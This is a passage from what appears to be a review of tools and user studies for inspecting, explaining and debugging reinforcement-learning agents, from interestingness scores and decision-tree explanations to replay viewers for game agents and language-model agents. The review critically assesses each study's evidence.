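Trinh and colleagues then applied an anomaly detector to the agent's internal features. It did about as well as asking for help at random, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. To see how much improvement was possible, they trained two helper policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods, and their behaviour suggested why the others had missed the coin. The helper that received the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal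 features asked less often with the coin (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all.

If so, no formula applied to those internal features could flag the missed coin in time. However, this experiment did not include IxDRL, and a late signal is less of a problem for someone reviewing replays than for an agent asking for help. Episodes with low confidence at the wall would be worth watching from the beginning, and a viewer who knows what the coin is for would spot the fault immediately. The fix may then be simple, since Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

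### A thousand traces from each of three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio tried IxDRL on agents in three simulated tasks, recording 1,000 traces of each. They stopped training before the agents reached their best possible performance so there would be limitations to find.

| Task | The agent's job | Results | Scores available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bounce a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks | Mean reward 110 ± 143 | All except familiarity |
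| Hopper | Hop forward on one leg | Mean reward 3,415 ± 105 | All seven |
| StarCraft II combat | Command troops to destroy an enemy building | Success 36%, defeat 25%, time-out 39% | All except stochasticity and familiarity |

IxDRL first averaged each score over all steps and plotted the averages as a profile of each agent. The Hopper agent performed very well and consistently, yet its mean confidence was −0.8, while the StarCraft agent, which succeeded about a third of the time, had a mean confidence of about 0. Ranking these two agents by confidence would therefore put the less competent one first.

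Sequeira and Gervasio explain that hopping is repetitive and that many individual choices make little difference. Hopper's training method, Soft Actor-Critic, probably contributed because it rewards randomness. Hopper's actions are also continuous, so IxDRL calculated confidence with a different formula.

The value scores seem to fit the results better, but they may not be comparable between agents. Hopper's mean was above 0.5 and the other two agents' means were negative, which Sequeira and Gervasio say is expected because Hopper performs best. However, the formula implies that IxDRL rescales each agent's values to that agent's own range. If so, an agent that expected a tenth as much reward in every state would have the same value score, and Hopper's high mean would show only that it spent most of its time near the top of its own range.

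The StarCraft agent gives orders to four types of unit, and IxDRL computes confidence and riskiness for each type and for their average. These ten scores, out of the agent's 13, largely duplicate each other, so a developer learns roughly one thing when all ten drop together. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reports an earlier version of the StarCraft study, gives mean scores for seven groups of traces. Mean confidence ranged from −0.37 to 0.72 across the groups, and each group's mean riskiness was within 0.13 of its mean confidence.

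The same paper reports mean incongruity between −0.01 and 0.01 in every group, and concludes that the agent clearly over- or underestimated some situations. This doesn't follow from the averages, because a mean of −0.01 over a typical 160-step episode could come from two serious errors of −0.8 or from a slight overestimate at every step.

One agent's scores over time seem more useful than the overall profiles. The Hopper agent's confidence score for its foot joint rose and fell with each hop, reaching about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump. A developer could compare a plot of these scores with the replay to check that confidence peaks when the foot matters most.

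### Five clusters of Breakout episodes

Sequeira and Gervasio next tested whether the scores could sort episodes into meaningful groups. They averaged each score over each Breakout trace, calculated the distances between traces, and grouped similar ones. A trace here covers one life rather than a whole game. In the table, "lives" means lives remaining.

| Cluster | Traces | Lives | Score | Length in steps |
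|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.5 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 13 | 248 ± 238 |
| 1 | 226 | 3.7 ± 0.5 | 318 ± 29 | 2,879 ± 1,131 |
| 2 | 70 | 1 ± 0 | 359 ± 0 | 740 ± 0 |
| 3 | 190 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 29 ± 15 | 332 ± 181 |
| 4 | 63 | 2 ± 0 | 37 ± 0 | 166 ± 0 |

The researchers watched replays from each cluster and found that the clusters matched different stages of the game and degrees of success. In cluster 0, the agent loses a life early without achieving much. In cluster 1, it also starts with most of its lives but destroys a large part of the wall. In cluster 2, it breaks through at the sides and sends the ball above the wall to destroy bricks from behind. Cluster 3 covers the end of the game, when the agent fails to hit the last few bricks. In cluster 4, it loses a life to a ball deflected near the bottom right.

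This is a helpful overview of 1,000 traces. The grouping used neither the game score nor the number of lives, but it isn't fully independent of the game score because the value score comes from a network trained to predict reward.

The zeros in the table mean that all 70 traces in cluster 2 have the same score and length, as do all 63 in cluster 4. Sequeira and Gervasio say the traces within each cluster show exactly the same behaviour, so they are probably near-copies of two sequences of play. Grouping near-identical traces is an easy test for any clustering method. A viewer needs to watch only one trace from each of these clusters, and the 1,000 traces contain less variety than their number suggests.

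Sequeira and Gervasio divided the traces into five clusters, although the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer each trace is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, favoured 14. They chose five because it gave a better balance between the number of clusters and their sizes. The paper doesn't describe the 14-cluster version, so it's unclear what the extra clusters would have separated. Cluster 0 contains nearly half the traces and most of the early failures, and a finer division might have shown several reasons for those failures.

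In the earlier StarCraft study, the coefficient favoured eight clusters, but the researchers used seven because one of the eight contained only a single trace. That makes sense for describing typical behaviour, but a developer looking for rare failures might want to watch that trace first.

### A drop in confidence about the Banshees

The last analysis examines what was happening in the StarCraft game when one of the agent's scores was unusual. The agent can capture buildings that give it reinforcements. The most valuable are Banshees, aircraft that can fly over obstacles and attack the main target, which has no air defences. The agent is normally very confident when commanding them, but in one trace its confidence dropped suddenly at around step 85.

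Sequeira and Gervasio looked for the cause with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features. They described each step of the game with 529 features, such as the health of both armies and the orders given to each type of unit. They trained a separate model of many small decision trees to predict each interestingness score from these features. If average confidence is 0.6 and the model predicts −0.1 for a step, the SHAP values for that step add up to −0.7. The features with the largest negative values account for most of the drop.

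The replay and the SHAP values linked the drop in confidence at step 85 to the same events. The Banshees had stopped attacking the main target and turned away from it, and the agent's units had begun to target enemy ground troops. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the agent's confidence fell because the Banshees had to help its ground units. They found similar patterns in other steps with very low confidence, and suggest keeping ground units out of combat once the agent has aircraft, either by guiding the agent or by changing its reward.

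This account is plausible, and a developer would have been unlikely to find that step by watching random replays. But SHAP explains the predictions of the decision-tree model, which had learned what tends to accompany low confidence. The features include the agent's own orders and movements, so some of them may be results of low confidence rather than causes. For example, the agent may have turned the Banshees around because it had no clear preference about what to do with them. To test their explanation, the researchers could have restarted the game just before step 85, kept the ground units away from the enemy, and checked whether confidence stayed high, but they don't report doing this.

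The accuracy of the decision-tree models is also uncertain. Sequeira and Gervasio randomly chose 80% of all time steps for training and tested the models on the rest. Neighbouring steps of the same episode are almost identical, so many test steps had near-copies in the training data, which probably made the models look more accurate than they would be on new episodes. Even so, the models for goal conduciveness and incongruity were too inaccurate to use. (The paper's figure of about 1.3 million training steps also looks ten times too high, because 1,000 episodes averaging 160 steps would provide about 128,000.)

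SHAP also showed which features most affect the value score across all episodes. These included the distance to the main target and the health of both armies, and value was higher when the agent was attacking the target from close by. Anyone who knows the game would expect these results, so they are reassuring about the method but give a developer little information about the agent's weaknesses.

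### Designers, operators and the missing user test

The researchers who built the toolkit and trained the agents also interpreted the profiles, clusters and SHAP values. Sequeira and Gervasio state that they did not run a user study, and call their experiments a necessary first step towards identifying what the scores can reveal. No user test of IxDRL seems to have appeared since. By Saulières's count, most papers in the field have no user study either.

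The intended users are also unclear. Early in the paper, Sequeira and Gervasio say the aim is to help end-users decide when to intervene. In the conclusion, they say the current toolkit is for agent designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, and that they are exploring alerts for non-technical operators.

A test with designers could give two groups the same 1,000 traces, one group with the scores and one without, and count how many known faults each group found within an hour. A test with operators would measure whether they step in at the right moments. *xSRL (2024)* is a useful precedent. It recruited 270 participants for studies that showed them the states with the highest estimated risk and asked, among other things, what the agent was likely to do.

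In Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study, the same kind of clip could help with one agent and mislead about another, which is a reason not to assume the result.

### Ranking whole trajectories by importance

IxDRL users have to choose which score to sort by. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, propose a single score for ranking whole episodes, which they call trajectories. At each step, they multiply the gap between the best and worst Q-values by a second factor, and then average the products over the trajectory. In the version that worked best, the second factor is meant to reflect how close the agent is to its goal:

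importance = average of [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × abs(V(s) / V(final state))

They also tried four other factors, including two similar to IxDRL's confidence and incongruity scores. They tested all of them on trajectories from Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed arm, and LunarLander, in which it lands a spacecraft. The trajectories came from throughout training, so they included both good and bad attempts. The table shows the averages for the five top-ranked trajectories.

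| Ranking method | Acrobot: steps | LunarLander: reward | LunarLander: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-gap alone | 70.0 | 116.87 | 1,000.0 |
| Q-gap × error in the value estimate | 70.8 | 117.37 | 1,000.0 |
| Q-gap × value rescaled to a known range | 70.0 | 120.59 | 1,000.0 |
| Q-gap × confidence | 73.2 | 121.27 | 871.0 |
| Q-gap × advantage over the average action | 70.0 | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| Q-gap × closeness to the goal | 68.8 | 207.13 | 319.2 |

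Fewer steps and higher rewards are better. In Acrobot, the new score saved only about one step compared with the Q-gap alone. The difference was much larger in LunarLander, where the five trajectories with the highest Q-gap all reached the 1,000-step limit, while the new score selected successful landings.

But it's not obvious what the importance score adds. The recording already includes the reward and length of every trajectory, so a developer who wants to see the best attempts can sort by reward. The method itself relies on this data when it picks the top-ranked trajectory with the best outcome to explain.

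The closeness factor can also be misleading when values are negative. In Acrobot, each step gives a reward of −1, so a state 50 steps from the goal has a value of about −50 and a state two steps away has a value of about −2. If the final state has a value of −1, the formula gives factors of 50 and 2, which makes the more distant state look much closer to the goal.

As a further test, Clifford and colleagues took the best trajectory under each score, forced the agent to take a different action at each step, and let it continue. For the trajectory chosen with the new score, every alternative was longer in Acrobot and earned less reward in LunarLander. For the trajectory chosen with the Q-gap alone, some alternatives were better. They count this against the Q-gap because they want to explain why the agent's path was the right one. A developer looking for mistakes would learn more from the Q-gap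 trajectory, since it includes at least one step where another action would have worked better.

Clifford and colleagues present the method as a way to build trust in deployed agents, but they report no tests with people. They designed the ranking to bring up an agent's best attempts, including successes from a training run full of failures. A viewer who saw only those attempts would probably overestimate the agent. They acknowledge that the ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, because most of its trajectories are almost equally good. For such agents, they suggest looking for the few critical states within a single trajectory.

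## Tools that answer questions or guide a review

A ranked list of episodes is of limited use to someone with a specific question, such as whether the icy-road car ever brakes on a straight. Some tools let viewers ask such questions, then compute the answers from the trained agent's policy or recorded episodes. Others give viewers a list of questions about the agent to answer themselves.

### How PolicyExplainer computes an answer

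PolicyExplainer, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022) present in *Why?*, is a visual interface for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. All its answers come from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on a state's features that leads to an action. The tool looks up the policy's action in each state of the environment and trains the tree to reproduce those actions. Mishra and colleagues let their trees grow until they were at least 99% faithful to the policy. Fitting the data this closely would normally be overfitting, but the training data covered every state, so the trees would never be applied to a new one.

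Each path through the tree is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". The tool uses the rules to answer three kinds of question:

- Why this action? It follows the path for the current state and shows the conditions along it.
- Why not another action? It finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action, and shows the rules for both states together.
- When does the agent take this action? Of all the paths that end in the action, it shows the three that cover the most states.

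Viewers ask a question by clicking on an action or dragging from the chosen action to an alternative. The interface gives each feature a horizontal line, labelled with the values that satisfy the rule, and draws the rule as a coloured band across the features it uses. The band gets thinner as fewer states meet the conditions. For a "why not" question, the band splits where the two rules diverge. A pie chart shows what share of all states the rule covers.

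The tree for the icy-road car might contain only one test, whether there is a bend. If a viewer asked why the car drives on along an icy straight, the answer would be that there is no bend. If the viewer asked why it doesn't brake, the tool would show that it brakes at bends. Neither answer mentions ice, and a viewer who notices this without help from the tool can work out that the car ignores the road surface.

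The rules describe which features separate one action from another, not what the agent's network computes, and a different tree might fit the same policy equally well with different features. The "when" answers also rank rules by how many states they cover, not by how often the agent visits those states. A rule for 200 states the agent almost never reaches would therefore rank above a rule for 20 states it passes through in every episode.

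### One question about a taxi

The taxi world is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and four marked stops. The taxi has to collect a passenger from one stop and take them to another. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 20 for completing the trip. The 500 states differ in the positions of the taxi, the passenger and the destination.

Mishra and colleagues describe an invented user, Gary, who wants to confirm that the taxi will fetch the passenger first. He picks State 31, where both the passenger and the destination are south of the taxi, and sees that the policy moves south. The Q-values for north and east are only slightly lower, which makes sense because a step in the wrong direction wastes little more than the time needed to come back.

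Gary clicks on the action to ask why. The tool follows State 31 through the tree and shows that the rule depends on the positions of the taxi and the passenger. It also displays a sub-goal, picking up the passenger. The rule leaves out the destination because it makes no difference yet. States 28, 29 and 30 differ from State 31 only in the destination, and the policy moves south in all of them.

If Gary asked why the taxi doesn't try to pick up the passenger now, the tool would look for the most similar state in which the taxi does try. The taxi would presumably be at the passenger's stop in that state, so the two rules would differ in the taxi's position.

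The taxi's policy has no fault, and the answer confirms what Gary already believed. Gary also examines a block-stacking robot that has to bring two boxes to a goal. The robot has room for both, but its policy is to carry one at a time. Gary notices that its path passes a box without picking it up. He asks why the robot moved east instead, and the two rules show that it picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. A "when" question confirms that this holds everywhere.

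Gary can now predict what the robot will do, which is progress, but the rule restates in general terms what he saw in one case. He can't tell from it whether the researchers intended the habit or it came from a training fault. In fact, they had trained the robot to be cautious. He also would have had no reason to ask if he hadn't looked at that path.

The interface helps viewers choose a state by listing 50 of them in order of importance. It measures importance as the gap between a state's best and average Q-values, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. The icy straight would be near the bottom of this list too.

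### Trust and correct understanding

Ten graduate students in computer science, with little or no experience of reinforcement learning, tried both PolicyExplainer and a text interface. Hayes and Shah's 2017 method produced the text by writing out all the conditions that apply. With each interface, the students read nine answers about the taxi, three for each kind of question, and told the researcher when they thought they had understood.

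| Question | Average time with PolicyExplainer | Average time with text |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Why not another? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When this action? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

Some students gave up on text answers partway through, and the averages leave out those attempts, so the table probably makes text answers look better than they were. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

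The students also explained in their own words each answer they had finished reading, and every explanation was correct with both interfaces. With the pictures, though, they read two of the three kinds of answer faster and were less likely to give up. The study tested whether they understood the answers rather than the agent, since nobody had to predict what the taxi would do in a new state.

The ratings differed much more. Every rating of how understandable PolicyExplainer was exceeded every rating of the text, and the trust ratings hardly overlapped (Mann-Whitney U = 0 and 2, both p < 0.005). The taxi was the same in both conditions, so the display alone raised people's trust. The taxi deserved that trust, but no student saw a faulty one, so the study can't show whether such clear pictures would also make people trust an agent that didn't deserve it. Huang and colleagues could examine this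 in their highway study because they included a worse policy.

The students compared pictures with text on only one of the three tasks. They also spent ten minutes exploring all three with PolicyExplainer alone, imagining they were supervisors who had to report unexpected behaviour. All ten looked at the stacking robot and considered it the most interesting case. Mishra and colleagues write that the answers helped the students understand the robot's behaviour, but don't say how many worked out the one-box rule.

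In the HIV-treatment task, an agent reads six measurements, such as the number of infected cells, and recommends one of two drug types, both or neither. Three HIV and vaccine researchers examined the agent while someone familiar with the tool operated the interface. They interpreted the answers correctly and found them easier to use than the text. One was pleased that the agent gave similar patients the same drugs, and also identified one state as an outlier. This expert feedback is useful, but the study didn't test whether they could recognise a bad recommendation, which matters far more for a treatment tool than whether the display is easy to read.

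### Reviewing an agent step by step

After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, gives viewers questions instead of waiting for them to ask. It adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised for reviewing training exercises. A facilitator leads one or more viewers through seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
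3. Before each decision under review, they establish what is supposed to happen. In practice, viewers predict the agent's next action.
4. Viewers watch the decision and describe what happened.
5. They explain why they think it happened.
6. They write down what they learned from this decision.
7. After the last decision, they write down what they learned overall.

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) introduced the After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) process in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, a qualitative study. In two qualitative studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said that AAR/AI helped them organise their thoughts, and some used the agent's own predictions to show that it was wrong. Neither paper compared people who used the process with people who didn't.

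Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people who played strategy games but had never taken a course in AI, and showed them an agent losing a game built on StarCraft II. In the game, two sides try to destroy each other's bases by buying troops for a top and a bottom lane at up to 40 decision points. Before each purchase, the agent uses neural networks to predict the opponent's move, the state that would follow, and its own chance of winning. The explanation showed these predictions for five of the purchases the agent had considered.

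The researchers picked two decisions that contained a total of ten known errors. In one error, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two Immortals, a type of troop, in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per round. In another, buying two Marines instead of one changed the predicted chance of winning from over 99% to 0.1%. The researchers based the errors on mistakes the agent had really made, but exaggerated some to make them easier to notice.

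Both groups predicted the agent's purchases, watched the replay and saw the same explanation. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group also wrote down why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish each row of the explanation before starting another, and answer the same kinds of questions about every problem they found. The other 32 wrote down only what the agent had just done, then looked for problems in any order they chose.

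| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Known errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Reports that matched a known error | 18% | 12% |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the last only barely (p = 0.046). The AAR/AI group also had a larger share of correct reports, which suggests that it searched better as well as harder. Simply reporting more problems would turn up more errors by luck, but it would not make the reports more accurate.

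Khanna and colleagues report that the odds of finding any particular error were 5.9 times as high with AAR/AI as without it. They describe AAR/AI participants as almost six times as likely to find an error, which overstates the effect. If 8% of people found an error without AAR/AI, that odds ratio would mean that about 34% found it with AAR/AI, roughly four times as many.

Both groups made predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting helps, although it is the most distinctive part of the process. The benefit must come from the extra questions, the fixed order, the optional labels for problems, or a combination of these.

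Participants using AAR/AI still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, even though the researchers had chosen the decisions to review and allowed up to 40 minutes for each. The low share of correct reports is harder to interpret because the answer key contained only errors in the agent's predictions. Someone who correctly pointed out a bad strategy would presumably have received no credit, although a person deciding when to rely on the agent might care more about the strategy.

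*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) extends the idea to people who work alongside an agent. It describes a review tool for a team of one person and one agent, and proposes using the review transcript to improve the agent's policy.

### From a lost game to one prediction

Someone reviewing a real game would have to choose which of up to 40 decisions to examine. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) redesigned the AAR/AI interface to support this choice. The review now takes place at three levels.

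| Level | What the viewer sees | What the viewer writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Charts of the whole game: the health of the bases, the troops in each lane and the predicted chances of winning | Which moments deserve a closer look, and why |
| Decision | A replay of the chosen moment, and a summary of what the agent predicted and what happened | A prediction of the agent's action, then a description of what it did |
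| Explanation | The agent's predictions for each purchase it considered, which the viewer can expand one at a time | Any prediction that looks wrong, and a possible reason |

The paper illustrates the levels with a usage scenario about an invented player, Jane, who knows StarCraft II but not AI. The events come from a game that the researchers' trained agent played. Jane starts with the charts and sees that the agent's bottom base begins to lose health at decision 13, and that the opponent has been building up troops in that lane since decision 11. The summary shows that the agent expected the opponent to buy one Immortal at that point, but the opponent bought nine Marines.

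Jane predicts that the agent will respond by defending the bottom lane. In the replay, it buys troops for the top lane instead. The explanation shows that the agent gave most of its options a 98% to 99% chance of winning, so she concludes that it underestimated the threat. The estimates are stranger at decision 13, where the agent gave two purchases that differ by a single Marine 98.7% and 0.5% chances of winning.

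The scenario makes a good case that the three levels fit together. But Tabatabai and colleagues wrote it around faults they had already found, and nobody tested whether a real player would follow the same path. The experiment by Khanna and colleagues didn't test this either, because its participants reviewed decisions that the researchers had selected. The episode level, the main addition, is therefore untested.

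In the scenario, Jane also writes that the strange result at decision 13 came from the network that predicts the next state, but nobody checks her diagnosis. In the experiment, a very similar error, also involving one extra Marine, came from the network that estimates the chance of winning. Jane may still be right about her case, but if she is wrong, an engineer who followed her advice might retrain the wrong network.

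### Asking about a team of robots

Questions about a team of agents are harder to answer because each agent acts on what it can see nearby, and the recordings may not show the order in which different agents acted. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the source of the team summaries mentioned earlier, also presents a method for answering questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?"

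Suppose robot 2 always completes task A before it joins robot 4 for task C. Robot 1 does task B on its own, and the recordings don't show whether it does so before or after C. The answer would be that A must be completed before C and that B may also need to be. To produce this answer, the method converts the recorded situations into lists of true-or-false features and finds the shortest logical formula that separates the situations in which the robots did C from the rest. For a "why not" question, it compares the viewer's situation with successful runs and lists what is missing. For a "what next" question, it lists the tasks that directly follow and those that might.

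Using "may" to describe uncertain features is accurate, but such features can dominate an answer. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain features and no certain ones.

The user study, published in November 2025, used a smaller search-and-rescue problem with four robots and four tasks. The 21 participants came from university mailing lists and earned a bonus for correct answers. Each used both the new method and an older one that explains every robot separately and merges the results, in an order that varied between participants. For each method, they answered two prediction questions of each type.

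Participants gave significantly more correct answers with the new method on all three question types (t = 9.65 for "when", 13.23 for "why not" and 12.05 for "what"). With only two questions of each type, t-values this large imply an average gain of at least 0.8 correct answers out of 2. The paper reports that the extra information about uncertainty did not increase response time, but gives no response times. Participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust, which agrees with the accuracy results.

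Part of the gain came from the design of the test. In the paper's example of a "what" question, the explanation lists two tasks that will come next and one that may. Participants then had to tick every task that could come next, which they could do by copying the list. The older method leaves out uncertain tasks, so its readers had no way to get such a question fully right. The "why not" questions give more convincing evidence for the new method, which had its largest effect there. For these, participants read why a robot had failed on one map and predicted whether it would succeed on another.

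The study is good evidence that clear answers help people predict a team's behaviour, but the researchers chose all the questions, so participants didn't have to think of their own.

### What viewers think to ask

The strongest evidence for letting viewers choose what to watch comes from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a system that finds clips matching a viewer's request. Viewers use menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which a simulated car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded play for matches.

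In a debugging task, people with some knowledge of AI did better with ASQ-IT than with HIGHLIGHTS summaries. They also formed their own hypotheses about the agent, then confirmed or rejected them. Viewers of a fixed summary can form hypotheses too, but they can't request clips that might refute them.

People without technical training can learn to make these requests. In a separate study, 38 people matched requests to clips and written descriptions after about ten minutes of training. They got roughly 90% right on four of the six questions, where guessing would give 25%. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the conditions on the middle of the clip.

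The same study shows a limit of menus. When the researchers asked which situations people would like to see, most mentioned critical ones, such as obstacles on the road, merging lanes and emergency vehicles, which were difficult or impossible to request through the menus. The menus contain only what a domain expert thought to include, so if a developer never considered ice, viewers couldn't ask about it even if they suspected a problem.

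Viewers may not suspect that an agent has a fault. The AAR/AI experiment offers the most direct evidence on this, because people who searched the explanation in their own way found only 8% of the errors. Written prompts nearly tripled that share. Tabatabai and colleagues similarly argue that free exploration may not suit people who know the domain but not the AI system. However, the AAR/AI experiment compared two ways of reviewing the same material, whereas the ASQ-IT debugging study compared viewers' own questions with clips that a program had selected.

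Asking about an outcome takes less foresight than asking about a cause. A viewer who has never thought about ice won't ask how the car handles it, but might well ask for every clip that ends with the car off the road, and those clips would all show icy roads. Jane's review also started from an outcome, the lost game. Sorting the traces by a score, as in IxDRL, could also reveal something odd to ask about.

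A search can find a failure only if the recordings contain it. If a driving agent crashes only on icy roads and the library contains none, a request for crashes will return nothing, and the viewer may conclude that the agent doesn't crash.

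## Replay viewers for developers, from game agents to language models

Developers who are still training an agent often don't know what to search for, and they may have several versions of it to compare. For *VISITOR* (2023), Metz, Bykovets and colleagues interviewed reinforcement-learning experts about how they examine agents. The experts mostly watched videos or looked at metrics such as total reward, and none regularly used heat maps. The researchers then built the VISITOR tool, which connects the metrics to the recordings.

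### Linking a map, a reward plot and a replay

VISITOR's map has a point for every recorded state. A screen from an Atari game contains thousands of pixel values, so the tool places the points with UMAP, a method that reduces such data to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar states close together. Lines connect the points in the order the agent visited them, so each episode becomes a path. Episodes from different agents or stages of training share the same map.

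The reward plot shows the reward at each step, the running total, or the reward still to come. A detail view shows the game screen at one moment, the probability of each action and, on request, a heat map. Choosing a moment in one view selects it in the others. A developer can move a slider along the reward plot to where the agent stops scoring, look at the screen, and find the same moment on the map. They can also start from an odd cluster on the map and go to the replay.

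The reward plot can also show the agent's value estimate next to the reward it went on to collect, which would immediately expose the icy-road car's mistaken estimate. The comparison can mislead when an agent discounts later rewards. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 1 point at each of the next 1,000 steps, a perfect estimate is about 100, while the undiscounted sum is 1,000. Metz and colleagues don't mention discounting when they describe the plot, and a developer who overlooked it would mistake this difference for a large error in the estimate.

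Another version of the map highlights decision points, where episodes diverge. It merges states that are closer than a set distance, bundles the paths between them, and marks the states where the number of paths in or out changes. DISAGREEMENTS also finds such moments, but it puts both agents in exactly the same state. VISITOR only compares recordings, so paths may fork because of chance events in the game, an agent's random choices, or a real difference between agents.

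### A stuck agent in Ms. Pac-Man

In one of the evaluation tasks, experts compared two Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with slightly different settings. Their diagnosis went roughly like this:

1. The reward plot had a recurring pattern in which the agents stopped collecting points.
2. The experts saw that both agents could get stuck, each in a different place.
3. On the map, the stuck states stood out when the experts coloured the points by action. Most of them recognised that the agents got stuck at the same points in different runs.
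4. One expert concluded that the first agent stayed in a corner because there was no immediate reward to draw it out.

The map helped show that the agent got stuck repeatedly, which a single replay can't show. The proposed cause is still a hypothesis. A developer could test it by starting the agent in the same corner with a pellet nearby and checking whether it moves, but the paper reports no such test.

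### What eight experts found

Metz and colleagues evaluated VISITOR in two rounds. Six people used the first version, five of whom had several years of practical experience in reinforcement learning. The researchers then added features, including the decision points, and tested the new version with two of the original experts and two new ones. Participants spent about 20 minutes on each of three Atari games. The researchers counted how many participants noticed particular events and causes.

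| Game | What there was to find | Experts who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Critical events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout | Narrow misses caused by an imprecise move just before the ball arrives | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout | A fix for some of these misses | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | Refilling oxygen is the skill that separates good versions of the agent from bad ones | 4 of 5 |
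| Seaquest | The agent has to collect divers before it can refill | 2 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The reward stops rising, and why | 6 of 6 |

The narrow misses are the most useful finding because they led to a fix. The agent chose each move at random, weighted by its action probabilities. If it gave the correct move a probability of 95% at each of the last five steps before the ball arrived, and one wrong move was enough to miss, it would miss 23% of the time. In this example, always taking the most likely action would prevent every miss. Six experts suggested this change, and Metz and colleagues say it prevents some of the agent's misses.

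The perfect score for critical events in Breakout is less impressive because most participants already knew that agents learn to tunnel through the wall. Few knew the other games in detail, which may explain the low score for divers. Someone who doesn't know that the agent needs a diver to refill its oxygen in Seaquest can watch it fail to refill and still not see what it should have done.

No group did the same tasks with ordinary videos and a reward chart, so the counts don't show how much VISITOR helped. The map may have contributed little in the first round, when experts found it hard to interpret and needed encouragement to use it, whereas the slider, reward plot and game screen quickly felt familiar. Two experts did, however, discover the oxygen refills on the map before they saw them elsewhere. The average rating for comparing agents rose from 4.4 to 6.0 out of 7 after the redesign,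 but the 6.0 comes from only two people.

### Diagnoses that nobody checked

Two other visual tools have only a worked example as evidence. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes one of them, Vizarel, which maps the agent's stored experiences as points. Points are larger where the agent's value estimate was further from what happened next. IxDRL uses the same error for its incongruity score. Selecting a point opens a plot of this error over the whole episode, and hovering over a step in the plot shows the picture for that step.

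Vizarel's worked example uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent's errors vary widely. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent overestimates its future reward, and they suggest training algorithms known to reduce this problem. But Vizarel plots the size of each error without its sign, so an agent that underestimated its reward could produce the same plot. Plotting estimated against actual reward, as VISITOR does, would help to show whether the agent overestimates or underestimates. The example does not include retraining the agent, so it provides no evidence that the suggested algorithms work.

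*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) focuses on training, because an agent's reward can rise while its performance gets worse. The tool plots which states the agent has visited, how confident it is, how much its policy changes between updates, and the gradients used to adjust the network's weights. In the paper's example, an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart loses confidence from episode 650 onwards, and its gradients fall almost to zero in episodes 666 to 672. Kalra and colleagues blame the vanishing gradients for the drop in performance, but these appeared about 16 episodes after the agent began losing confidence, so they can't have started that loss.

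The RLInspect paper also argues that confidence approaches 1 as a well-behaved agent finishes training. The simulated car is a counterexample. RLInspect converts Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^Q. On the dry straight, the car's correct values of 8 and 7 become 73% and 27%, so its confidence score is only 0.16, although it has nothing left to learn there. The score could approach 1 there only if the Q-values became wrong.

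### When the trace is mostly text

An agent built on a language model reads a description of its situation, writes some reasoning, and names an action. Its trace is mostly text, so people can read it without a map or heat map. A program called a harness connects the model to the environment. It writes the prompts, stores any memory, and extracts the action from the model's reply.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides 362 game tasks for training and testing such agents. It draws each game as a grid of characters with a legend. For every decision, its replay viewer shows together the grid, the model's written reasoning, its action, the resulting reward, and the contents of its memory if it has one. Developers can read the same grid that the agent received, with the same information missing. For example, in the survival game Craftax, grass and paths share a character,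 so an agent can't tell them apart.

A replay viewer should show the agent's memory because the agent may act on an old note. One Craftax harness keeps a plan and a list of landmarks, which it updates through separate model calls every five steps and after important events. The model's instructions include a warning that memory may be out of date. If an agent walked purposefully to an empty spot, the grid alone wouldn't explain why, but the memory panel might show a note about something that used to be there.

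The behavior in a replay also depends on the harness and observation format, as well as the model. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum Craftax reward when given the character grid and 0.3% when given the game's original text description. Each figure averages only five episodes, but the gap is large. Someone who watched only the text-description replays could easily conclude that the model can't play the game.

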